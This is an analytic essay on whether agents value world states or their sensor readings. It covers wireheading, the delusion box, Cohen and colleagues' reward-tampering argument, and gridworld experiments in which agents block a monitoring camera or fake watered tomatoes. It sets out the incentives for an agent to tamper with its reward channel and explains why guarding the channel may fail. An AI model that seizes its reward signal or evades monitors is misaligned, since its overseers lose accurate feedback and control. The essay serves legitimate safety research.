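Suppose the filter predicts a temperature of 20, uncertain by about one degree, and a bias of 0, uncertain by about two. The reading is 25, so the residual is 5. If noise is negligible and the errors in the two predictions are unrelated, the filter divides the residual in proportion to the squares of the uncertainties, 1 to 4. The estimated temperature rises to 21 and the estimated bias to 4.

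This division is only a guess, and further readings improve it only if a biased sensor and a warm room would produce different readings. With one sensor and no other information, they would produce the same ones. The reading is 20 whether *T* is 20 and *B* is 0 or *T* is 15 and *B* is 5. If neither changes, a million readings of 20 give the filter no more information than the first did. Running the heater may not help either. If it warms the room by two degrees an hour whatever the temperature, the reading rises by two degrees an hour in both cases, because a constant bias doesn't affect the difference between readings.

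A second sensor known to be accurate would give *T* directly. If the second sensor has an unknown bias of its own, the two readings reveal only the difference between the biases.

The filter can also use what the engineer knows about how the room loses heat. With the heating off and 5 °C outdoors, a room at 20 °C cools at 1.5 degrees an hour, while a room at 15 °C cools at 1 degree an hour. If the reading starts at 20 °C and begins to fall at 1 degree an hour, the room must be at 15 °C and the bias must be 5 degrees. But a room at 20 °C also cools at 1 degree an hour when it is 10 °C outdoors. If the controller's figure for the outdoor temperature is 5 degrees too low, the filter will attribute a bias of 5 degrees to a perfect sensor, and no later reading from that sensor will expose the mistake.

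### What the controller does with its estimate

Suppose this controller switches the heater according to its estimate of *T* instead of the sensor reading. When a lamp warmed the sensor by three degrees, an ordinary thermostat let the room settle at 17 °C. With this controller, the filter's estimate of the bias gradually rises by three degrees, and the room returns to 20 °C while the sensor reads 23 °C. In the behavioural sense, there is more reason to say that the controller prefers a warm room than that the thermostat does, because the controller keeps the room at 20 °C despite the lamp.

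The sabotage argument still applies at a later stage. If a technician adds three degrees to the estimate before it reaches the switch, the room again settles at 17 °C.

The controller also doesn't rank outcomes, since it only compares an estimate with a set point. An engineer could add a ranking by having the controller predict the results of several plans and choose the plan with the best score, but would then have to decide what to score. For example, a freezer might have a set point of −18 °C and a sensor that reads two degrees too low, with a filter that has estimated this bias correctly.

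| What the controller scores | Food | Sensor reading |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness of the temperature to −18 °C | −18 °C | −20 °C |
| Closeness of the reading to −18 °C | −16 °C | −18 °C |

The second design might suit an owner whose inspector checks only the temperature log. Both controllers have the same filter, the same estimate of the bias and the same ability to predict the effect of any plan. The first has a world preference in the computed sense. It scores food at −18 °C with an accurate sensor above food at −16 °C with a sensor that reads 2 °C too low, although the reading is −18 °C in both cases. The second can represent both outcomes but scores them equally. Modelling sensor error therefore makes the first controller's preference possible but is not enough to produce it.

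### The delusion box

The freezer's controller can't alter its sensor, but the rats in Olds and Milner's 1954 experiment could do something similar. They pressed a bar that sent current into the reward centre of their own brains, and the word "wireheading" comes from this experiment. Ring and Orseau's delusion box gives an artificial agent a comparable option.

The box lies between the agent and an inner environment. At first it passes on each observation unchanged, but at each step the agent can both reprogram it and act on the inner environment. The agents are idealised planners that consider every computable environment consistent with their history. Ring and Orseau also assume that each agent has explored enough to be as confident as necessary that the box exists. They discuss four agents, which differ mainly in what they value.

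| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward signal from 0 to 1 that comes with each observation | Sets the signal to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Does not use it consistently |

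Let *P* be the probability the reward-seeking agent gives to the box's existence, and *r* the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *P*, because the reward will be 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), because the reward can be at most 1 if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box if *P* is greater than 1/(2 − *r*). That threshold is about 0.67 for an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without using the box, and about 0.91 for one that expects 0.9.

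The goal-seeking agent's utility halves with each step of delay. If it could fake the necessary observations in two steps but would need five to actually reach the goal, it will use the box once *P* is greater than one-eighth (2²⁻⁵). Ring and Orseau present these as arguments, not rigorous theorems. *Delusion Box*, a short reference entry, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with an earlier argument that an ideal reward-seeking agent would find ways to control its reward channel.

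The reward-seeking agent is a clear counterexample to the view that an error model is enough. It only has to alter the reward signal, so the rest of each observation can reach it unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to drug use, but note that it can still reason and receive information from the world. It can know that the inner environment is sending a reward of 0.2 and that the box turns this into 1, and still rank outcomes by the number it receives. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they also lose information about the world.

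The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it would learn little from observations it had programmed itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that it is the only one of the four that behaves as designed. But its refusal doesn't prove that it has a world preference, because its utility depends only on its history of actions and observations, and is higher the less probable that history was. If it had nothing more to learn from a warm house, it would have no reason to keep the house warm.

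An agent can also take an interest in real events without having preferences about the world. Ring and Orseau next let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a program that repeats one action and makes the box output zero. They argue that the best possible reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent that cares only about survival. Once the reward-seeking agent has set its reward to 1, it only has to keep its program intact. It may need accurate information about real dangers to do this, but it would use that information only to protect its reward reading.

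### Utility computed on a model

Hibbard's agent computes utility from the inferred state of its environment. It learns a model during a training period before adopting its permanent utility function. The designer doesn't know in advance what the model will contain, so the utility function has to describe the relevant variable, and the agent matches that description to something in its model.

In the earlier example with three on-off variables, the agent scores points for guessing the one it doesn't observe. It can discover that this variable exists from the two it does observe, without a second sensor. Apart from occasional random changes, their values repeat in a seven-step cycle. The pair "on, off" comes just before "off, off" at one point in the cycle and just before "on, on" at another, so something else must determine what comes next. The agent can also overwrite its observations for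 a few steps and then stop. The cycle usually resumes where it would have been without the interruption, so the position in the cycle must be stored outside the observations.

Hibbard says that such agents decline the delusion box because they need accurate observations. In his second example, the agent directly observes the important variable. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one, and the agent earns a point each time it correctly predicts the next value. The agent can be certain of three predictions out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages 0.875 points per prediction. It would average 0.5 if it permanently replaced its observations.

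This result depends on the agent identifying the right variable. The description in the utility function refers to the environment variable that the agent observes, but the agent's model also contains the observation itself, which has the same value as long as the agent doesn't interfere. If the agent matched the description to the observation, it could score 1 every time by making the box display whatever it had just guessed. It would then have a reason to use the box, even though its model of the box would be as accurate as before.

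Hibbard acknowledges that a description may match nothing in the learned model, or match several things. The agent may then fail, or keep exploring until it finds something that fits. He thinks designers will usually know enough about the physical world to write good descriptions, and suggests a utility function that depends on John Smith's health. The agent would have to recognise John Smith and distinguish his health from things that normally accompany it, such as a good medical report. Even a description that perfectly matches a variable in the model doesn't help if that variable, such as the happiness of ghosts, corresponds to nothing real.

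The model also has to be accurate about which readings to trust. Hibbard compares the delusion box to a film on television. He knows that films are make-believe, so what he sees on the screen changes his model of the story and not of the real world. An agent that didn't separate the two could treat the box's output as information about the real world.

An agent might also rewrite its own utility function and then use the delusion box. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard explains why he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict. His model predicts that as an addict he would stop valuing his health and relationships, and he values them now. In the earlier paper, he proves more generally that, under certain assumptions, an agent that judges possible changes by its present utility function won't replace that function. But the proof doesn't require a utility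 function based on a model, so an agent that valued only its sensor readings would have the same reason to keep valuing them.

Hibbard gives two examples but no proof for any broad class of agents. He does establish that an agent can have a delusion box, understand it and decline to use it. His examples and Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent together show that two agents with good models of the same box can treat it in opposite ways, depending on which variable their utility functions refer to.

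### Two hypotheses about reward

In Hibbard's approach, designers describe the important variable before the agent starts. In reinforcement learning, designers send the agent rewards and leave it to learn which actions earn them. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent that has to learn its goal this way can never distinguish the reward signal from what the signal is supposed to represent.

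Cohen explains the idea with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The designers point a camera at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward. Cohen assumes away the problem of measuring how good the world is, leaving only the problem of getting the measurement to the agent.

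The agent can form two hypotheses about its goal:

- *World hypothesis*: success is a good world, and the number reports it.
- *Signal hypothesis*: success is a high number reaching the agent.

As long as the camera works, both hypotheses fit every reward equally well. Bayes' rule then leaves their relative probabilities unchanged:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the rewards on the world hypothesis) / (probability of the rewards on the signal hypothesis)

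The fraction equals 1, so a thousand years of ordinary rewards would be no more informative than a single day of them.

As an experiment, the agent might cover the camera with a card that says "1". It would then receive a reward of 1, as the signal hypothesis predicts. The world hypothesis can explain this only if it includes the claim that a card on the camera causes a misreport. With that addition, both hypotheses predict a reward of 1 and differ only on whether it counts as success. A model of sensor error therefore saves the world hypothesis from refutation but provides no evidence for it. As Cohen and colleagues write, "no observation can refute" the idea that the sending of the reward was what satisfied the designers.

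Even a small doubt about the goal can affect what the agent does. Suppose it has done useful work that raised the number on the box to 0.8, and it gives the signal hypothesis a probability *q*. Adding the card would raise its success from 0.8 to 1 if the signal hypothesis is true and make no difference if the world hypothesis is true. The expected gain is 0.2*q*, which is positive unless *q* is 0. If *q* is 0.01, the gain is only 0.002, so a small disadvantage would be enough to deter the agent. The card might have such a disadvantage, because the agent could no longer use the camera to check whether its later work was succeeding.

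The argument for tampering thus depends on the size of *q*. The signal hypothesis is simple in one respect, because the agent already has the signal and needs no theory of what makes a world good. A designer could try to make the agent strongly favour the world hypothesis from the start, but would then have to give it a description of the goal, as Hibbard proposes, and that description would have to be accurate enough.

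The agent must also be able to interfere with the signal. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* says that one of Cohen and colleagues' assumptions fails for simple systems with restricted actions, but that an advanced system with internet access could have many complex actions available. A program that can only move chess pieces can't put a card over a camera, whatever it concludes about its goal, so, like the thermostat, it would give no sign of which hypothesis it had adopted. Another assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent could probably beat a less capable one in a game that can be won. If designers tried to guard the camera from such an agent, they would be the less capable side.

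A deeper objection is that a trained agent may have no hypotheses about reward. The introduction to the interview mentions arguments that models don't automatically pursue reward, and that reward may not be the main target of advanced agents in practice. During training, reward determines how an algorithm changes the agent. This could produce an agent that waters dry plants because training reinforced watering, even though nothing in it represents reward. Cohen and colleagues' argument concerns an agent that forms hypotheses about what its rewards mean and plans accordingly. Whether training produces such agents is an empirical question.

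### Experiments with learning agents

Researchers have studied these questions in *gridworlds*, small computer games in which an agent moves between squares. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues, includes one based on a suggestion by Toby Ord. The agent is supposed to water tomato plants, but it can also use a bucket that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The reward it observes depends on how the tomatoes look, while the experimenters keep a hidden score for how well it does the real task. They can compare the two to see whether the agent only appears to succeed.

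*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a gridworld in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent receives 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each step. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, the episode continues and the agent can push both boxes into the hole. The point for the second box offsets the penalty for up to a hundred extra steps, so an agent that looks far enough ahead has a strong incentive to block the camera.

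The main experiment used a simple agent that stores a value for every action in every state. When training took the whole episode into account, the agent learned to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues then tried combining a very short planning horizon with approval from an overseer, who judges how useful each action is likely to be later. With this training, the agent pushed one box into the hole and did not block the camera.

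The agent that blocks the camera earns its points from boxes that really do go into the hole. It blocks the camera only because the camera can end the episode, whereas a wireheader would be after a false reading. If we take the agent's stored values as a ranking, it prefers two boxes in the hole to one, which is a preference about the state of the grid. The designers wanted only one box, so they and the agent disagree about how the world should be. Tampering with a sensor is therefore not sufficient evidence of a preference about readings, since an agent may do it to get a result in the world, as a burglar does by covering a security camera.

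The other agent's restraint doesn't prove that it shares the designers' goal either. Farquhar and colleagues explain that even if such an agent "knows" how to tamper without detection, it won't "choose" to, because it doesn't "care" about the rewards of later actions (their quotation marks). They also say their method removes an incentive created by training but doesn't guarantee that the agent will never tamper.

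Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to this task. In the original team's released data for agents based on small neural networks, ordinary training led to tampering in 91.5 per cent of cases and the alternative method in none. Heath then replaced the ideal overseer with one that had to learn which actions to approve. The best agents trained under this overseer never tampered in the tests, but they completed the intended task only about 12 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 100 per cent under the ideal overseer. Heath attributes the low completion rate to training runs that were too short. Because these agents seldom got even one box into the hole, the tests give little evidence of what they would do with the camera if they were more competent.

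Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models on text versions of the 2017 gridworlds. In the tomato task, two models had observed scores about three or four times their hidden scores. A third had a smaller gap, and the fourth had none. Çağatan and Zhao say the large gaps are consistent with the models exploiting the observations.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that these models preferred tomatoes that only looked watered. The instructions contained the grid, the agent's symbol and the available actions, but did not mention tomatoes, a goal or a reward. The researchers had also not trained the models on the task. A model could have used the bucket while exploring or by accident, and all four performed far below the maximum on both scores. Telling a model its goal can make a big difference. In a boat-racing task, one of the four did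 much better when the instructions told it to complete laps, although another did even better without that instruction.

Good scores can be accidental too. In a different task, a square on the grid may switch the agent off, and the hidden score rewards an agent that doesn't avoid it. One model scored very well because it mistook the square for an object to collect. When the square stopped it, the model concluded that it had picked the object up. It behaved as the designers wanted, but its stated reasons had nothing to do with accepting interruption.

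Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller language models on four of the tasks, but not on the tomato task. In two tasks where the observed reward was flawed, training mostly raised the observed score much more than the hidden one. The models quickly settled on a strategy that earned some reward. They often never tried the safer strategy, so we can't say they preferred the worse one.

A further task shows how much the training reward can differ from a model's own account of its goal. The agent has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water, and it loses a point for each step. Some of the smaller models learned to head for the water. Çağatan and Zhao read what these models had written and found that they were reasoning about reaching the goal but had mistaken the water for it, probably because both end the episode. Training reinforced the mistake because the reward favoured short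 episodes, and an agent that quickly entered the water lost fewer points than one that searched for a long time without success.

A better experiment on preference would give an agent the same reward under both of Cohen's hypotheses during training, and separate the hypotheses only afterwards. Researchers could train an agent to water tomatoes in a garden with no bucket, so that every tomato that looked watered was watered. They could then add the bucket, make sure the agent understood what the bucket did, and let it choose between watering and using the bucket. An agent that kept watering would be responding to more than the appearance on which its reward had depended. The check is essential because an agent that mistook the bucket for a sprinkler might use it whichever preference it had.
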